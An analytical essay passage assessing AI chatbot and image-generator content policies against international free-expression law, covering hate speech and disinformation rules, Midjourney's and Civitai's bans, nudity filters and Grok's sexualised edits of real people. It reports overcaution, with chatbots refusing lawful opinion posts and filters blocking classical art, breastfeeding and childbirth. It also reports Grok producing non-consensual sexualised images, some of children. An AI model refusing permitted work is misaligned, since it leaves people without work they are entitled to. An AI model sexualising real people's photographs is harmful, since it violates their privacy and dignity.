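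The overall ranking is less informative. Less than one percentage point separates third place from fifth, and Grok probably gained because its developer, xAI, had no rules on hate speech or disinformation that could be faulted as vague. This is consistent with Article 19, which never requires a restriction, but the ranking doesn't measure how well a provider protects the targets of incitement.

### What the written rules leave out

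To judge legality, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues asked whether each hate speech rule identified whom it protects, why the company restricts the speech, what content it covers, and who is exempt. They took these four questions from a 2019 report by David Kaye. Of the seven providers with such rules, only Mistral gave a closed list of protected characteristics, though its terms of service ended a similar list with "etc." The researchers credited three providers with describing the forbidden content in some detail. None of the seven gave a clear reason for its rule or a clear exemption for people such as journalists.

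Researchers who study harmful content have the same problem as journalists. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) found that five providers' terms varied widely in strictness and precision, and identified complications for research in security, social science and psychology.

Providers did slightly better at defining disinformation than hate speech, with four of the seven attempting a definition. But none specified a harm that justified its whole disinformation rule. A few mentioned health or elections, which explained only part of what they banned. No provider clearly stated a legitimate aim for its rules on hate speech or disinformation.

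The study's necessity criterion was whether a company had considered alternatives to restricting speech, identified the least intrusive one, and shown that it worked. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got full marks, which was generous because the evidence was mostly that they had tried to reduce refusals. Meta, for example, reported that refusals on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% to below 2% between two versions of Llama. This shows that Meta measures one drawback of its restrictions, but not that banning hate speech is the least intrusive way to protect anyone.

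Calvet-Bademunt (2026) developed the approach further in *AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML. The paper proposes concrete criteria, based on the three parts of the test, that technical teams can check when drafting disinformation rules and enforcement guidance. Calvet-Bademunt applied the criteria to eight providers' policies as they stood on 21 January 2026 and found vague prohibitions, poorly specified theories of harm and little discussion of less restrictive alternatives. These findings closely resemble those of 2025, so the drafting had apparently not improved much.

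EU DisinfoLab's *Terms of (dis)service* compares chatbots' misinformation rules and suggests that they already seem inadequate, partly because most providers leave fact-checking to the user. The same policy can be both too broad and inadequate, since a rule may cover a satirist while the provider enforces it too loosely to stop someone inventing patients for a fake clinic.

### When hatred becomes incitement

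The Future of Free Speech does not argue that providers should permit every kind of hate speech. Its studies draw on the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN document published in 2013 that helps reconcile Article 19 with the duty in Article 20 to prohibit incitement. The plan distinguishes speech that a state may treat as a crime, speech that may justify a civil or administrative penalty, and speech that deserves no legal penalty although it is intolerant or uncivil. To decide whether speech is serious enough to be a crime, it considers six factors:

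- the social and political context;
- the speaker's status;
- whether the speaker intends to incite an audience against a group;
- the content and form of the speech;
- how widely it spreads;
- how likely it is to cause harm, and how soon.

If a party leader tells a crowd to drive a minority out of town tonight, a week after a mob burned some of the minority's houses, all six factors point towards incitement. If a student asks a chatbot to write the same speech for a play, the words may be identical, but there is no crowd, no intent to incite and little prospect of violence.

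Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama argue that the spread of speech is probably less of a concern for chatbots than for social media. A post goes to other people as soon as its author publishes it, whereas a chatbot's answer goes only to the person who asked for it. They think the other five factors differ less obviously between the two. Still, in 2024 they found that chatbots' hate speech policies were even stricter than those of social networks.

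Publishing a chatbot's answer is a separate act from generating it, even though a user can paste the answer into a post within seconds. The social network and the courts can respond to the publication with better evidence of its audience and context. The argument is weaker when the request reveals a plan for wide distribution. Someone who asks for 5,000 versions of a speech against a minority, each for a different account, is not meaningfully having a private conversation.

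This doesn't justify the refusals in the 2025 study, even though the six American and French models refused only Facebook posts. The researchers had chosen lawful opinions about subjects of public debate, and spreading a lawful opinion widely doesn't turn it into incitement.

The Rabat factors also have limits as a standard for companies. They set a threshold for criminal punishment, and a provider may have good reasons to decline a request that no state should punish. A chatbot also has little information about a user's status or the situation in their town. The factors are therefore more useful for drafting rules than for checking each answer.

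The current rules differ in how close they come to that threshold. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective since 20 November, mention hatred only as "hate-based violence" and separately ban threats, intimidation and harassment. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users to promote "hateful behavior", which it does not define, or discriminatory practices based on protected attributes. Its list of attributes no longer ends with "any other identifying trait", as it did in 2025, but it still begins with "including", so it remains open-ended. A user who wants a hostile essay about a religion's doctrines would find OpenAI's rule easier to apply.

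OpenAI's current policy is less clear about politics. It has no clause that names disinformation, but it lists "political campaigning" as a forbidden use under a general ban on manipulating or deceiving people. A volunteer could not tell from that text alone whether the policy forbids all leaflets for a council candidate or only deceptive ones.

### One clause, tested and redrafted

Anthropic has changed its disinformation rule since the 2025 study, which quoted a ban on users who "create and disseminate" misleading information about a person or group. The current policy, in force since 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, uses the phrase "create or disseminate". Read literally, the new rule covers a user who uses a text generator to draft a misleading paragraph and deletes it without showing anyone.

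The same rule also forbids creating or disseminating "false or misleading information related to medical, health, or science issues". The questions in the 2025 study are a convenient way to test this prohibition.

Anthropic's clause appears under a heading about disinformation. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) defines disinformation as false or misleading information spread deliberately to deceive, manipulate or advance an agenda, and misinformation as the kind shared without malice. The clause does not make this distinction. Read literally, it covers a parent who is sincerely wrong about a vaccine, a teacher who puts errors in a worksheet for pupils to find, and a novelist writing dialogue for a quack. The policy protects clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction, but that protection is part of a different clause, on impersonation.

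The clause names neither a harm nor an aim. Article 19(3) lists public health as an aim. That is a reason to restrict some medical falsehoods, such as telling people with diabetes that they can stop taking insulin, but not a false claim about the age of Saturn's rings. General Comment 34 rules out general bans on mistaken opinions about past events, and Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues stress that falsehood alone does not justify a restriction.

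**Necessity.** There is evidence of a real risk. Modi (2026) tested six chatbots and found that Claude and ChatGPT resisted every type of prompt for health disinformation, while Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Gemini had substantial weaknesses. Providers can evidently train models to refuse such requests. But Modi's headline result doesn't show how many legitimate health questions the two stricter chatbots would refuse, or how much Claude's refusal protects the public when other chatbots comply. The clause mentions no milder measure, such as a correction.

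A version that would do better might read:

> You may not use our services to write health claims that you know are false and want other people to believe, if acting on them is likely to cause serious illness, injury or death. For example, you may not write fake testimonials telling people with diabetes to stop taking insulin. This rule protects public health. It does not apply to fiction, satire, teaching, research, journalism or sincere argument about disputed science. If a correction is enough to prevent the harm, our models will add one. Otherwise, they will refuse and name this rule. You may appeal if we restrict your account.

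The redraft treats the mistaken parent differently from the person writing fake testimonials. A correction may well help the parent, while a refusal would leave the parent no better informed. The person writing testimonials would delete a correction, so refusing is reasonable. The words "you know" are hard to apply because a chatbot can't establish what a user knows, and some users will lie about it. Often, though, the request makes the purpose fairly plain, as when someone asks for invented patients.

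The narrower clause would also allow some material that Anthropic may want to stop, such as false articles about climate science. Anthropic's separate rules against fake news outlets, fake personas and hidden sponsors would still cover organised deception on any subject. A single misleading article by a real person under their own name would no longer break this clause, which is probably the right result under Article 19(3).

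Uncertainty about facts is a better argument for narrow misinformation rules than for vague ones. If scientists may change their view of a claim next year, a provider should be slow to ban people from making it, unless believing it is likely to cause serious harm. Providers might prefer vague wording because facts change. A commentary from Loyola University Chicago criticises Meta for giving a similar reason in its misinformation rules for social media, which don't define misinformation.

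Abbas and colleagues examined 409 laws and policies on misinformation and related harms. They found that older measures relied heavily on broad bans on "false information", while newer ones increasingly target specific harms such as election interference. Courts in India and Mongolia have struck down measures that let officials decide what is true. *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy* (2025) reports that Anthropic made a similar change, replacing a broader restriction on political content with one limited to deception, disruption of democratic processes, and the targeting of voters or campaigns.

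Even so, redrafting can fully satisfy only the legality and legitimate aim requirements. To satisfy necessity, Anthropic would need evidence that corrections fail in the cases where its models refuse, and that the refusals prevent some harm. It could publish that evidence in the reports it releases with its models.

### The policy binds users, but training shapes answers

A well-drafted clause might not change what a chatbot writes, because it applies to users, while training and filters shape the answers. In the 2025 study, Anthropic's written rules scored second highest, yet Claude answered the smallest share of prompts among the six American and French models. Meta's rules scored lowest of the six, and Llama answered 95% of prompts. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results show no sign that better drafting leads to fewer refusals.

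The policy has some influence on training. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that developers often filter forbidden content out of the training data and train models to refuse requests that would break the policy. OpenAI did both for GPT-4. However, the policy's effect on the model also depends on the people who choose examples and rate answers as helpful or harmful. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues note that companies rarely disclose the criteria for these ratings in detail.

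Anthropic acknowledges part of this gap. According to its policy, a block by its real-time safeguards "does not by itself indicate a violation of the Usage Policy". This helps users who fear losing their accounts, but it does not identify which rule, if any, the block enforced.

The legality requirement works much better for account suspensions than for refusals, where the user may have broken no rule. A suspension involves a published rule, a person accused of breaking it and a penalty, and OpenAI lets users appeal if they think it has enforced its policy wrongly. Banning a user for spreading "misleading information" raises the same problem as a fine under a vague statute.

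Providers keep wide discretion, even over account penalties. OpenAI can exempt approved partners case by case, and Anthropic can tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Article 19 exists largely to restrain governments, so it is odd that a government can negotiate terms with Anthropic while a citizen has to accept the public ones. A provider could reduce this problem by publishing which rules it has relaxed and for what kinds of customer.

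Ball and Hackemann avoid the gap between policy and behaviour by applying human rights to alignment itself. They count it as misuse when developers shape a model's output in ways that violate internationally recognised rights, including freedom of expression and access to information. A provider could not then defend a model's refusals by pointing to a well-written policy. But anyone applying this approach would still need to know what the developers meant the model to do.

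### Model Spec and constitution as law

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the company's rules above instructions from developers who build on its models, and developers' instructions above users' requests. It illustrates many rules with sample replies. Anthropic's constitution began as a list of principles. In January 2026, the company replaced it with a long explanation of the values it wants Claude to have. The new version contains a few absolute prohibitions and leaves most other cases to the model's judgment.

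The Model Spec comes closer to meeting the legality requirement. Kaye wanted companies to explain their rules with detailed cases, and its sample replies give users a fair idea of what to expect. Anthropic's approach makes legitimate aim easier to assess because readers can examine the company's reasons, but users will find it harder to predict how Claude will weigh those reasons in a particular conversation.

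Neither document is a law that users could break. Each can still serve one function of law, which is to limit the discretion of whoever applies the rules, in this case the model. The documents also help identify unintended refusals. If a chatbot refuses a request for a Facebook post that its provider's document clearly allows, the refusal is an error that the provider should correct. If the document calls for the refusal, the rule itself can be judged and the company can be asked to defend it.

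This only works if models apply the text consistently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) explains why they may not, using Anthropic's original method of training with a constitution. A model answered potentially harmful requests, and a copy of it criticised each answer against one randomly chosen principle. The model then revised the answer, and developers trained it on the revisions. Later, a model chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and those choices guided further training. At each stage, the effect of a principle depended on how a model interpreted it.

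A principle such as "minimize harm" might cover only physical injury, or also hurt feelings and damaged reputations. A model that takes the narrow view will write a harsh post about a religious leader, while one that takes the broad view may refuse. He et al. warn that a model can switch between such interpretations unpredictably. In one demonstration, they told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift during a deadly epidemic and had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift to protect them from infection. When told later that some time had passed, it let them out under the same laws because keeping them there might do more harm than good.

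Courts limit such variation by following earlier decisions and having higher courts correct lower ones, and American judges can strike down a law that is too vague to guide conduct. He and colleagues found no comparable safeguards in the training of AI models, so they tested two substitutes on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In the first, they revised ambiguous rules until a panel of models disagreed less about whether an answer complied. In the second, they kept the rules unchanged but instructed the models how to interpret them, much as judges follow conventions for reading statutes. Both made the panel's judgments significantly more consistent.

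A provider could use the same method to test a usage policy before publishing it. It could ask several models which of a few hundred health requests break Anthropic's current clause and which break a narrower one, then compare how much the models disagree about each. No legislature has had such an easy way to look for ambiguity in a draft. But agreement among models is weaker evidence of clarity than agreement among people, because models with similar training may all interpret "misleading" too broadly. Since the legality requirement is meant to let users foresee what a rule forbids, the provider would also need to have ordinary users judge the same requests.

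## Image generators: a ruler's likeness and nudity in art

Anthropic's clause on health falsehoods stated no aim, but one was easy to supply because public health is on the Article 19(3) list. Some image bans can't be matched to a listed aim this way. Midjourney, a San Francisco company with a popular image generator, blocked users from making pictures of China's president, and the first reason its founder gave in writing is not on the list.

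### A ban on one president

In 2022 David Holz, Midjourney's founder and chief executive, told users on Discord, "We just want to minimize drama." He wrote that political satire was "pretty not-okay" in China, and that letting people there use the tool mattered more than letting anyone make satire with it. In 2023, when users could still make pictures of Joe Biden, Vladimir Putin and other leaders, Stanley-Becker and Harwell brought these posts to wider attention in *Trump, the Pope and Yoda*.

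PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2023) describes a test in which its reporters asked Midjourney for a photorealistic portrait of Biden surrounded by Disney characters and got one. When they replaced Biden's name with Xi's, Midjourney replied that the phrase "President Xi" was banned and that they could lose access for getting around the filter.

Avoiding drama is not one of the aims listed in Article 19(3). Neither is keeping the Chinese market, which critics suspected was Midjourney's motive. Holz denied that motive. "We're not motivated by money," he wrote, according to a copy of the Washington Post's report on Prasashan. He considered access for people in China the greater good.

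That reason has some merit. People in China also have an interest in making and seeing pictures, so Midjourney could argue that it limited one group's expression to protect another's. But the threat to Chinese users' access came from the Chinese government, not from satirists. If a provider could justify a restriction by a government's likely reprisals, any government could create a legitimate aim by threatening to block a service, and the most repressive governments would get the most protection.

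Holz also suggested that satire could endanger users in China. Their safety would count as a right of others, but a state relying on it would have to show a direct and immediate connection between the picture and the danger. Holz gave no example of anyone in China being harmed because a stranger abroad had made a picture of Xi.

The ban would have failed the necessity test anyway. It blocked flattering portraits as well as satire, yet anyone who typed "president of China" quickly got a picture of Xi. Midjourney could have applied the filter only in China, or kept pictures of Xi out of areas where users see each other's work. The AI researcher Henry Ajder pointed out to the Washington Post that the ban also limited Chinese activists, inside and outside the country, who were presumably among the people Holz wanted to help.

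The result on legality is mixed. The error message named the forbidden phrase, which users could not rely on when Gemini refused to criticise the Thai king. But Holz said that Midjourney had blocked "a bunch of words" about various countries after complaints from local users, and he would not publish the words, again to minimise drama. Users had to find out for themselves that "Afghanistan" was blocked.

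Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* now name no leader, so they don't show whether the block on Xi is still in place. They forbid "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures" and allow Midjourney to punish users who violate the "spirit" of the rules without breaking any of them. On paper, this treats all rulers equally by protecting them all from insult, much as lèse-majesté laws protect monarchs.

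### A ban on two candidates

In March 2024 Midjourney began blocking pictures of Biden and Donald Trump before that year's presidential election. Nover reports in *Midjourney quiets down politics* that Holz told users, "I don't really care about political speech."

Despite that remark, this ban had a much better claim to a legitimate aim. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that a state may restrict expression to protect the right to vote and may limit opinion polls just before an election. A convincing fake photograph of a candidate being arrested could mislead voters in the last days of a campaign, when nobody has time to correct it.

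But the Committee adds that such restrictions must not impede political debate, and Midjourney's ban covered far more than deception. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans AI Images of Trump and Biden Ahead of Election* (2024) reports that when the Associated Press asked for "Trump and Biden shaking hands at the beach", it was warned that the prompt was banned, and a second attempt triggered an abuse alert. Midjourney could have blocked realistic photographs and allowed cartoons, or put a visible label on every picture of a candidate. The election ban therefore probably fails the necessity requirement, while the ban on images of Xi fails the earlier requirement of a legitimate aim.

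Midjourney's guidelines still forbid images made "for political campaigns or to try to influence the outcome of an election". The second half of that rule is very broad, since most political cartoonists hope to influence somebody's vote.

Safety research can spread this kind of rule without anyone asking what it is for. *SafeVision* (2025) presents an image filter whose restricted categories include politicians, protests, political posters and political memes, and cites the policies of OpenAI and other companies as references. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a set of prompts for testing image generators' safety, counts caricatures of political leaders as a risk. A provider that adopted a filter built on these categories would block caricatures without having decided why, and any aim behind the rule would be another company's.

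### Civitai and its card processor

Holz chose Midjourney's rule. Civitai, a site where people share image models and use them to generate pictures, changed its rules in 2025 because other companies required it to.

404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that the site lost its credit card processor and would stop taking cards on 23 May 2025. Users could then no longer buy "Buzz", the site's currency for generating images, or start a membership. Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai had already banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes, and made content showing real people harder to find, according to 404 Media. Civitai (2025) told its users that some payment companies consider AI platforms high risk if they allow mature content, "even when it's legal and moderated".

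The day before the cut-off, Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images of real people. The notice, *Policy Update* (2025), calls this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". The removal covered private individuals and public figures, including pictures suitable for children.

Civitai was responding to a serious problem. People had used models from the site to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and preventing that protects the rights of others. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. But a ban on only sexual images of real people would have served the same aim. Civitai's rule also removed an image of a fully dressed prime minister falling off a bicycle, and it is hard to see whose rights that protects.

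Civitai looked for milder options. In the same week it offered annual memberships, sold Buzz in bulk, and prepared to accept cryptocurrency and direct bank transfers. It evidently did not think it could manage for long without card payments.

Other companies soon made similar changes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that in July 2025 Tensor.Art, a competing site, "temporarily" restricted pornographic content and depictions of celebrities, also because of payment processors. At the end of that month Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, banned sexually explicit output. Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that Stability's core models would therefore no longer be available in its generator. Stability had launched Stable Diffusion in 2022 with few restrictions on sexual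 images, and its chief executive at the time had said that people were ultimately responsible for using it ethically and legally.

If competing sites depend on the same few payment companies, one company's decision about risk can close several sites to the same user at once. This weakens the comparison with a ghostwriter who turns down a job, which holds only if other ghostwriters decide independently. Such a payment company has more influence over lawful pictures than any single generator, which strengthens the case for publishing its conditions.

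### What to do with a commercial aim

One response is that restrictions with commercial aims fail the Article 19(3) test. This follows the article's text, and Kaye took much the same view when he rejected companies' "own private interests" as a standard. On this view, Midjourney should have lifted its ban on images of Xi.

Anyone who gives the same response would also condemn Civitai for giving in, although if it had resisted, it might have lost most of its income and its users might have lost the whole site. The response also gives companies a reason to change their explanations instead of their filters. If Holz had written "user safety" where he wrote "drama", Midjourney would have had an aim on the list without unblocking any words. Reviewers would have to check what the filter blocks, as they can with the ban on Xi, instead of trusting the stated aim.

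Another possibility is to read the list of aims more widely for companies. Benesch has argued that human rights law must be reinterpreted before companies can use it, and a reinterpretation could add an aim such as keeping a service in business. Civitai could then pass this part of the test. Midjourney could also pass if China were a big enough market, and a bigger market would strengthen its excuse.

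Adding a commercial aim to the list in Article 19(3) seems the worst of the options. The UN Human Rights Committee warns that "the relation between right and restriction" must not be reversed, and a commercial aim would come close to reversing it. Almost any refusal saves a company money, trouble or embarrassment, so the list would no longer exclude anything, and only the necessity test would limit refusals. Governments might also use the new aim, for example to silence critics of a national technology company.

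The remaining approach is to treat the freedom to run a business as one of the "rights of others" and weigh it against the user's expression. The ICCPR contains no such right. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights does, but the UN Human Rights Committee refers to rights in international human rights law generally, and one regional charter is weak support for a worldwide standard. The word "others" is also a problem, because a state that restricts speech to protect a shopkeeper is protecting someone else, while Midjourney is relying on its own interests when it blocks a picture to protect itself.

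Business freedom fits better outside Article 19(3)'s list of aims, as a reason to let providers decide what kind of service to offer. A publisher may specialise in children's books, and Midjourney may offer a generator with no gore or nudity. Business freedom is a much weaker reason to let a company draw every world leader except one. It also affects how much anyone can fairly ask of a provider whose restriction has failed the test. Midjourney could have dropped its ban with little obvious harm to its business, but Civitai had a payment deadline a day away, so the payment companies bear much of the responsibility for Civitai's ban.

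This combination of the first and third approaches seems the most sensible, but it requires someone to judge how badly a company needed the restriction, and the evidence is in the company's private accounts and correspondence with other firms. The public knows what Civitai's payment partners wanted only because Civitai chose to disclose it.

### Whose morals

Most large generators also restrict nudity. If a state banned nude pictures, it would probably cite public morals, which Article 19(3) lists as a ground for restricting expression.

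The UN Human Rights Committee once gave governments a lot of room to restrict expression on moral grounds. In *Hertzberg v. Finland* (1982), it found no violation when the Finnish state broadcaster censored programmes about homosexuality, reasoning that morals differ widely between countries and that a broadcaster cannot control who is watching. It has since changed its position. In General Comment 34, it said that limits could not rest on morals drawn from a single tradition and had to respect the universality of human rights and the principle of non-discrimination. In *Fedotova v. Russia* (2012), it ruled for a woman whom Russia had fined for describing homosexuality as normal on posters she displayed near a school.

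*From 'Margin of Discretion' to the Principles of Universality and Non-Discrimination* (2022) argues that the Committee has not made clear when a moral standard comes from many traditions, and that the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties do not support its newer position. It also cites the legal scholar Neville Cox, who observes that many states take morality to mean what they themselves believe to be right, not a collection of other societies' answers.

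The first fault matters for image generators because companies apply one rule to users all over the world. Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, suspect that American Puritanism influences the rules of American providers. If so, the rules might look like the morals of a single tradition, although many religious traditions value modesty and several could support a ban on explicit pictures. It's much harder to find several traditions that would ban every nude. Indian sculpture, African tribal art and much European church painting include nude figures with metaphorical meanings.

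Providers don't usually claim to be protecting morals. Midjourney requires "Safe For Work" content to keep its platform welcoming to "the broadest number of users", so its stated reason is the audience it wants. ConductAtlas (2026) found its ban on adult content still in force in September. Older disputes about art also involved mixed motives. A report on artistic freedom by the UN's expert on cultural rights (United Nations, 2013) lists political, religious, cultural, moral and economic motives for restricting art, and combinations of them.

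### What artistic freedom adds

International law protects art by name, as the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 noted in *UNHRC* (2013). Article 19(2) of the ICCPR lists art among the forms of expression it protects, and a companion treaty, the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, requires states to respect the freedom that creative activity needs.

Restrictions on art must pass the same three-part test as restrictions on news reports, and the UN Human Rights Committee has applied it strictly. In *Shin v. Republic of Korea* (2004), South Korea had convicted a painter under its national security law for a picture of rice planting that the courts considered sympathetic to North Korea. The Committee found a violation because the government had not shown exactly what threat the painting posed. General Comment 34 cites the case for this standard of proof.

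A government that wanted to ban a nude would therefore have to explain what was wrong with that particular picture. Very few filters work this way, and many check the words of the request before any picture exists.

### What the filters blocked

Riccio and colleagues tested five generators in 2024: three from Stability AI, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 through Microsoft's Bing, and Midjourney. They wrote 161 prompts, mostly for realistic pictures of people in socially stigmatized situations, and sent each prompt to each model. Of the 805 attempts, 24.17% were censored in some way, including through blocked prompts, black screens and blurred pictures.

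| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Any prompt containing "nude" or a related word | All five models blocked it |
| A breastfeeding baby | All but Midjourney blocked it |
| A person giving birth | Only DALL-E 3 produced pictures, and they were incorrect |
| A pole dancer | All but Midjourney blocked it |
| An online sex worker | All five blocked it |
| An assassin, a smuggler or a mafia boss | None blocked it |

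The filter on the word "nude" blocked a reworking of Modigliani's *Reclining Nude* and a picture of museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. When the researchers left the word out, Stability's models produced versions of Botticelli's *Birth of Venus* and Titian's *Venus of Urbino*, and Midjourney produced Michelangelo's *David*, with some nudity. Riccio and colleagues infer that the models were matching keywords rather than judging context.

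The Stability models and Midjourney had a second filter that examined finished pictures, and it accepted Botticelli's Venus. Keeping that filter and removing the keyword block would have been a less intrusive way to stop pornography, which is relevant to the necessity requirement. DALL-E 3 would have needed more work, because it interfered with 83% of the prompts about artistic nudity, often after accepting their wording.

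Riccio and colleagues also see gender bias in the results, noting that the models blocked the pole dancer but allowed the mafia boss. That comparison is weak because one prompt suggests sex and the other crime, so a filter against sexual content would treat them differently whatever the person's gender. A better test would be to request a topless man and a topless woman in the same pose. The blocking of childbirth, breastfeeding and menstruation is stronger evidence. None of these subjects is sexual, and a filter that treats them as indecent mainly removes pictures of women.

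Some companies write the distinction into their policies. One of Adobe's content policies counts the "female breast with nipple" as nudity, but not the male one. Plenty of countries make the same distinction, so the rule might count as reflecting the morals of many traditions. It would still have to satisfy the principle of non-discrimination, which is harder because the rule treats the same part of the body differently by sex.

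The evidence on minorities is less consistent. At least one model censored requests for an obese person and a person with severe acne, and four of the five censored requests for a person with syphilis. But none blocked requests for a person with a gender non-conforming appearance or one undergoing gender transition. Four models refused to depict anorexia, and a provider might have a fair public health argument for that refusal, because such pictures can encourage eating disorders.

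The study's figure of 24.17% is not the rate an ordinary user would have encountered, because the researchers chose prompts they expected to cause trouble. They also ran each prompt only once, although the same prompt can succeed on a second try. The models are also old. OpenAI said in 2025 that it was moving away from blanket refusals, while Stability AI became more restrictive by banning explicit output.

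Some newer research measures the opposite error. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, study the harmful pictures that generators can produce and the limits of moderation. Providers need both kinds of study, because a filter that blocked every nude would score very well on a test that counted only the harmful pictures it let through.

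### Age checks and OpenAI's adult mode

Other services handle nudity without a complete ban. All 161 prompts returned thousands of results in Google's image search, where users can turn off the SafeSearch filter. Adobe permits nudity behind a "Mature Content Wall" and may make exceptions for documentary or educational material. An image generator's provider has some reason to be stricter than a search engine, because a generator makes new pictures and a search engine finds existing ones. That reason is good for a picture of a real person but hard to apply to an imaginary figure in the style of Titian.

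An age check would also be less restrictive than a ban. The strongest reason for restricting sexual material is to protect children, and an age check limits the restriction to them, though it requires adults to give up some privacy.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025, and the company delayed it twice. In March 2026 OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The company wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, as Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports. In September the plan still had no launch date and the existing limits on erotic content remained, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT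 avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

A state could not keep a ban in place while it looked for evidence that the ban was needed. It seems unreasonable to hold OpenAI to the same rule. A company that delays a new product to study its effects on users is being careful, and users' health is at least close to one of the aims listed in Article 19(3). The investors' objections don't have the same justification, and outsiders can't tell how much they influenced the delay.

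Artists would have gained little from ChatGPT's adult mode in any case. It would have let adults who had proved their age ask for erotic stories, but it was for text only, and OpenAI would have kept its restrictions on explicit images, audio and video, according to Parameter.

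## Grok and sexualised images of real people

Midjourney's ban on pictures of Xi Jinping and Civitai's ban on real people both blocked pictures that would have harmed nobody. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed to block harmful ones. Around New Year 2026, it undressed people in photographs when strangers asked it to and posted the results on X, the social network Musk also owns. A filter against this would be among the easiest restrictions to justify under Article 19(3), but the article does not oblige providers to have one.

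### How many images Grok made

On 29 December 2025, X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. People asked Grok's public account to put women in bikinis, remove their clothes or change their poses. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Musk joined in at first, reposting generated pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis.

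Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimates that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made over eleven days. It classed 12,995 as sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center's total is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children.

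Neither figure is a count of abuse. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that the Center did not assess whether the people pictured had agreed to the edits, so the 3 million may include adults who edited photographs of themselves. Consent cannot excuse the images of children, which the Center put at about 23,000. That estimate rests on roughly a hundred pictures in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 18,000 to 28,000, which is more than 1,600 a day even at the low end.

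### What xAI changed

X first responded in early January by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). On 9 January X limited the feature to paying users. On 14 January xAI added technical barriers against edits that put real people in revealing clothing, and it blocked such images in places where they were illegal.

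The barriers did not stop all such images. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) noted that the changes reportedly covered Grok's public posts but not the Grok assistant inside X, and that it was reportedly still possible in Britain, France and Belgium the next morning to make pictures of real people in swimwear. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes on Grok's own website, including some of an American elected official, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

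Blocking by location is also a poor fit for this harm. If a stranger digitally undresses a photograph of a woman in Leeds, she is harmed even if the stranger lives in a country where that is legal. Location blocking would have suited Gemini's refusal to criticise the Thai king, because the legal danger in that case depended on where the user was.

### The inquiries

Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It welcomed xAI's changes but kept the investigation open. On 3 February it concluded that xAI, which built the image generator, was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to a timeline from Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom could still pursue X, which carried the images. In October it narrowed the case to illegal content and complaint handling, and began deciding whether X had broken the law.

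The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, according to The Herald's *Elon Musk’s Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026). The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks from Grok, as the Digital Services Act requires. The legal scholar Vergnolle notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that the investigation was still open in December.

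### A ban on undressing people

Suppose a provider publishes this rule: "Our models will not edit a photograph of an identifiable person to show them naked or in a sexual act unless that person has agreed." Most users could tell what it forbids, so it does well on legality.

A filter that blocks these images serves an aim listed in Article 19(3), respect for the rights or reputations of others. Those rights include the protection in Article 17 of the ICCPR against arbitrary interference with privacy and unlawful attacks on honour and reputation. Privacy is the stronger ground. A fake nude may do little to a woman's reputation if everyone knows that Grok made it, but it still shows strangers a sexual image of her without her consent.

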